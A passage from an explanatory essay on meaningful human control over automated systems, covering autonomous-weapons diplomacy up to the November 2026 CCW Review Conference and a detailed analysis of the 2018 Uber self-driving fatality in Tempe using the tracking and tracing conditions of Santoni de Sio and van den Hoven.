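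His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by an American military mental health team. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. People also see what they expect to see. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of them had reported that it was diving towards the ship, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing.

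Machines have made comparable mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The battery's crew were there to catch such errors, but they had little time and little information beyond what the system gave them.

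The main weakness in Arkin's proposal is that somebody has to supply the facts his governor works from. In the simulation, the aircraft already had data on which people were fighters and where the cemetery was. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found the campaign against these weapons, objects that nobody can define "civilian" in a way that a computer could apply to sensor data. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, but the farmer with the rifle would still be hard for a computer to classify, as he is for soldiers.

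Arkin also compares robots with frightened soldiers on the ground. An operator who controls a drone from a base is not in danger either, and can also wait before firing. Armies could therefore have some of the benefits Arkin describes without letting the machine choose its targets, at least where the radio link isn't jammed. They could also use his governor to check human orders and block the clearly unlawful ones.

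No army seems to have published a comparison of how often autonomous weapons and soldiers break the law in combat, so nobody can say whether Arkin's prediction is true. He has never claimed that current machines meet his standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. Even a machine that met it would obey whoever wrote its rules. A government that wanted a massacre could delete the rule protecting civilians, whereas with human troops it would have to persuade or frighten every soldier.

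### What comes from Wiener and what does not

That last point is part of Wiener's argument about who directs the machines. The demand for time to intervene also resembles his 1960 warning that people may understand a fast machine too late to stop it. The official in *God and Golem, Inc.* who uses a device to avoid responsibility is much like the man who presses the button whenever the computer prompts him.

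Wiener described people who are responsible but would like to seem otherwise, while Sparrow claims that sometimes nobody is responsible. Wiener did not make the dignity argument either. He used "degradation" to mean the way an organisation uses its own people, and he did not ask whether a weapon's victim is entitled to be killed by a human. Better human control of the missile would not have persuaded him to send his paper in 1947.

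Wiener seems to have had no documented influence on Article 36. Its founders came from the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, which explain much more about how they work than Wiener's ideas do. A few participants in the debate knew the cybernetic tradition well. Asaro had published a study of Ashby, the cyberneticist Wiener admired, but his case against autonomous weapons rests on human rights law. Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's warning about purposes in *Human Compatible* and also campaigns against autonomous weapons. However, his main fear is that a few people could launch millions of cheap weapons, which is a concern about the number of weapons more than their purposes.

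### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

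Officially, the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the chair stopped the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

The report describes an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Before the experts adopted this description, the chair explained that a system counts if people give it a category of targets and it selects which objects to attack, but not if the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves. The loitering munition would therefore count because it can select among launchers, while a weapon that could attack only the battery the scouts had found apparently would not.

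The standard that the experts adopted omits the word "meaningful". *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final report refers to "control and human judgment". The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" on its page for the September session.

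Meaningful human control depends partly on what counts as exercising control. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects its target. Italy's delegate described the final text as allowing direct or indirect control, in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. On these readings, a commander who sets an area and a time limit for the munition has already exercised control, and the text does not specify how large the area or how long the time may be.

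Other safeguards were dropped from the text in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The transcript of the later meeting confirms much of this. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorize important changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modification. Both countries still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations.

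### Russia, the United States and the supporters of a treaty

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Arkin hopes for this too, but Russia did not include his condition that the machines first be shown capable of it.

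The American delegation praised the description of the weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted several more years to work out how existing law applies, while states voluntarily shared what they do. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in October the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

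The Red Cross wanted immediate negotiations on a binding protocol. Its delegate told the meeting that the experts' old mandate was finished. The delegate also called the report a missed opportunity because it recalls general principles without giving specific guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle none of the open questions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported before the November conference that campaigners had asked for a one-year deadline.

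Singapore raised the most awkward objection for these supporters. It shares the hope for binding rules, but it doubted that a treaty would be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. The supporters can reply that waiting lets those states set the timetable, and that they have already had more than ten years.

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Excélsior adds that nine states abstained, including China, which says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. The majority was large, but support had not grown since the previous December. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted a resolution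 on the subject that month by 164 votes to 6. Such resolutions are not binding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on.

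Løvold describes how the text then became weaker. On Friday it proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night that became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

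Løvold openly favours a treaty and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president confirmed the dispute over "negotiate", without naming the countries that objected. He also said the coming work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, so prohibitions are still under discussion even though the mandate does not mention them.

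The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Nakamitsu is right, but the recommendation will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

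Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference. Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want such weapons, was among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to LB.ua, citing the Guardian. These countries could negotiate elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

Landmines offer a precedent. When negotiations under the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a separate treaty, which they finished in 1997. More than 160 states joined and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons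 could likewise restrain most of the world's armies without the major military powers, but the members most afraid of a neighbour outside it would face the same pressure to withdraw.

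## The fatal Uber test drive of 2018: finding the person in control

Campaigners first demanded meaningful human control over weapons, but the idea can apply to any machine that might kill someone. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. News reports by KPBS (2019) and Streetsblog SF (2019) named the pedestrian as Elaine Herzberg and the driver as Rafaela Vasquez. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

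### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, travelling at about 71 km/h (44 mph). Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified each object, for example as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and used the class to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would stay in that lane, and that an object it could not identify would stay still.

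Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

Multiplying the car's average speed between two records by the time between them gives the distance it travelled, and adding these distances backwards from the impact shows how much room it had left at each record. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At v metres per second, it therefore needed v²/(2 × 9) metres to stop, which is about 22 metres at 20 metres per second.

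| Seconds before impact | Class and predicted path | Distance left | Full braking distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle; no path predicted | 110 m | 22 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle; staying in the next lane | 76 m | 22 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle; stationary | 50 m | 22 m |
| 1.5 | Unknown object; stationary, partly in the car's lane | 28 m | 21 m |
| 1.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | 22 m | 21 m |
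| 0.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | 4 m | 18 m |

The NTSB gives distances of about 107 and 74 metres for the first two rows, close to the estimates here. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, the car still had more than twice its full braking distance, so the software could have stopped the car in time if it had correctly predicted Herzberg's path at that point.

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. In theory, full braking could still have stopped the car with about a metre to spare, but that margin is smaller than the error in the estimates, and brakes take a moment to build up force.

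But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needed 27 metres to stop. When a hazard called for harder braking, the software delayed braking for one second, in case the hazard was not real or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver during that second. Uber had also decided that the software should not brake hard merely to soften a crash it could not prevent. So after that second, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

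Removing the one-second delay alone would not have saved her. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds. The car would probably still have hit her at about 50 km/h.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

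### What the driver and the company did

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip, which Uber's rules prohibited. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which drivers noted unusual events, but its records showed that she had not.

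An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered 30 metres before braking and 22 while braking, and stopped 22 metres short. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver, which let it run more cars. A camera faced each driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company had no dedicated safety manager. It used motorized dummies to train drivers to watch for people crossing in the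 middle of the road, but its software made no allowance for such people.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Tracking and tracing

Less than three weeks before the crash, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, an account of what control over such a machine requires. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to do it,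 so the process doesn't respond to his reasons. A brainwashed man's behaviour may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper extends this theory to processes that include machines as well as people, and derives two conditions from it.

Tracking requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and therefore also to the relevant facts. A system that gives the right answer today may still fail this requirement, because it also has to give the right answer if the facts change. For example, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

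Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meet both parts of a test:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

This person does not have to be in control at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we trace the crash back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control.

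### Who met the conditions in Tempe

The car failed the tracking condition. Everybody involved had a reason to avoid killing a pedestrian, but until 1.2 seconds before the impact the car behaved much as it would have on an empty road. It did respond to one reason, the engineers' wish to avoid braking for false alarms, when a far more important one applied.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. Uber could rightly object that the system included Vasquez as well as the car, and that together they would have responded if she had been watching. But Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, which was good evidence that its drivers did not reliably watch the road.

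Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez largely met the first part of the test, since the NTSB found that she understood how the system worked, and she met the second because she knew that she was responsible for emergencies. But she had completed the same route 73 times, which gave her little reason to expect a failure, and she had no warning that the software was holding off the brakes. The engineers understood the braking limits because they had set them, but they relied on the driver to handle emergencies. The NTSB did not establish whether any of them considered a failure to brake their own responsibility. The managers had removed the second employee and had the camera evidence, so they could have understood the danger, but the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognized it.

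Whether anyone met the tracing condition therefore depends on how we read "in a position to understand". If the phrase covers people who could easily have found out, the managers met the condition, and Vasquez and some engineers probably did too. If it covers only people who grasped both the danger and their own responsibility for it, perhaps nobody did. The looser reading is better for judging people afterwards, because a manager should not escape blame by neglecting to look at recordings. But it does little to prevent a crash, since a manager who could have understood the danger but didn't will do nothing about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to serve both purposes, and they would have done better to separate them.

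On either reading, the car was not under meaningful human control, because it failed to track the relevant human reasons. The people who let it get out of control can still be responsible for that, just as the drunk driver is.

### The legal outcome

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on terms it did not disclose. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said she had found no basis for charging the company with a crime, and prosecutors charged none of its managers or engineers. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

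In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that after an accident people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the whole flight although automatic systems control most of it.

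Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. Watching the road was her main task, and she broke a rule she had learned in training. If Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van one second before the impact, an attentive driver could have done almost nothing, and blaming that driver would have been a much clearer example of what Elish means.

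Elish's argument is stronger as a criticism of everyone else involved than as a defense of Vasquez. Vasquez's guilt does not reduce the managers' responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them. But criminal law makes it easier to convict the person nearest the accident. Prosecutors could show a jury a video of one woman looking down, while Uber's failures consisted of many decisions by different people, most of which looked defensible separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's research on automation bias, which the NTSB also cites on complacency, suggests that a more conscientious driver, who probably would not have watched a television show, might still have eventually stopped monitoring the road.

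### Whose reasons count?

People often disagree about how a car should drive. Uber's engineers had a serious reason to avoid unnecessary braking, because another vehicle had hit a test car from behind in 25 of the company's 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents. A rule that protected pedestrians better might have led to more injuries in the cars behind. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to traffic, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian.

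Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. This is sensible, but Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing with a driver on board beyond what it required of ordinary traffic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about whether a car meets it, because they disagree about which reasons matter. An engineer therefore cannot test for tracking until somebody has decided which reasons matter, which is a question of what Wiener called know-what.

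They also accept that a system can do wrong while under meaningful human control. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the law of war, and it carries out the unlawful attack he wants, they count it as tracking his reasons. By the same logic, if Uber's managers had deliberately decided that people outside crosswalks were not worth braking for, the car would have been under better control than it was. This sounds perverse but makes some sense, because those managers would have been guilty of something much worse than negligence. But the definition refers to relevant moral reasons, and a wish to save money by endangering pedestrians hardly seems to be one. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, likewise thinks that current statements of the account are ambiguous, and he tries to resolve the ambiguity so that designers can use the account.

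### What if nobody satisfies tracing?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this could happen in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so there is a responsibility gap.

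A company might even benefit from such a gap. It could divide the work so finely that no employee understood the whole machine, and then point out that no employee was to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that people have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. At Uber, somebody chose to test on public roads without a dedicated safety manager, and we can trace the missing knowledge back to that choice. Their answer works less well if each manager reasonably believed that another had checked.

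Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to establish who is responsible before an accident happens. A company has to accept legal responsibility for how its self-driving cars behave, and prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat with offences such as dangerous driving for what the car does while driving itself. The main provisions are not due to take effect until 2027. They would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car still needed her to watch the road. The law settles only who must answer for a crash, and a company can accept that responsibility without employing anyone who understands what its cars will do.

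### Control with nobody watching

Vasquez's job was to watch, but the car was still not under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car can also be under control when nobody is watching, because control doesn't require anyone to be nearby or to act just before the event. They suggest, for instance, that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if the authorities give it a separate lane, where it would meet only situations that its designers understood.

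Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in Tempe with nobody at the wheel. Its staff can respond remotely to a car's requests for guidance, but they do not drive it. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. The local school district had reported further violations even after an earlier update meant to stop them. The recall was a real form of human control, since people could identify a fault and change how every car behaved. But this control works over weeks, and a car must stop within seconds for a child stepping off a bus. With nobody watching who could correct its mistakes in time, the car has to track the relevant reasons from the start.

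### From two conditions to requirements

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development* (2022), turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The Tempe car lacked at least the first three:

- Designers specify where a system may operate on moral as well as technical grounds. Uber restricted its car by map, speed and weather, but let it drive where people might cross in the middle of the road.
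- The people and the system have compatible ideas of what each will do. The software held off the brakes so that Vasquez could act, and she was not expecting to have to.
- People's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Vasquez was responsible for every emergency but had no say in the braking limits.
- Each action of the system has an explicit link to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Uber had no dedicated safety manager to provide one.

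Lucas Elbert Suryana and colleagues (2025), in *Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposed building tracking into the car's software. A supervising program checks how well the car's planned path fits the reasons people would expect it to respect, such as safety, efficiency and obedience to traffic rules, and makes the car plan again if the fit is poor. They tested this only in simulation. Such a program would have been little use in Tempe, because the car first got the facts wrong, and a supervisor relying on the same wrong prediction would have approved the plan. General frameworks for autonomous systems still leave each industry to work out the detailed conditions for its own machines.

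Uber's repairs after the crash were more concrete, although the company did not describe them in these terms. Its software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked even when that could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is weak evidence that it would prevent a future accident, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

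The company also put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and reduced the top speed to 40 km/h. The lower speed made the chime much more useful. If a driver looked away for three seconds as the car came out of the same bend, then took a second and a half to react, the car would have 74 metres in which to stop. It would need about 112 metres at the old speed, but only about 57 at 40 km/h.
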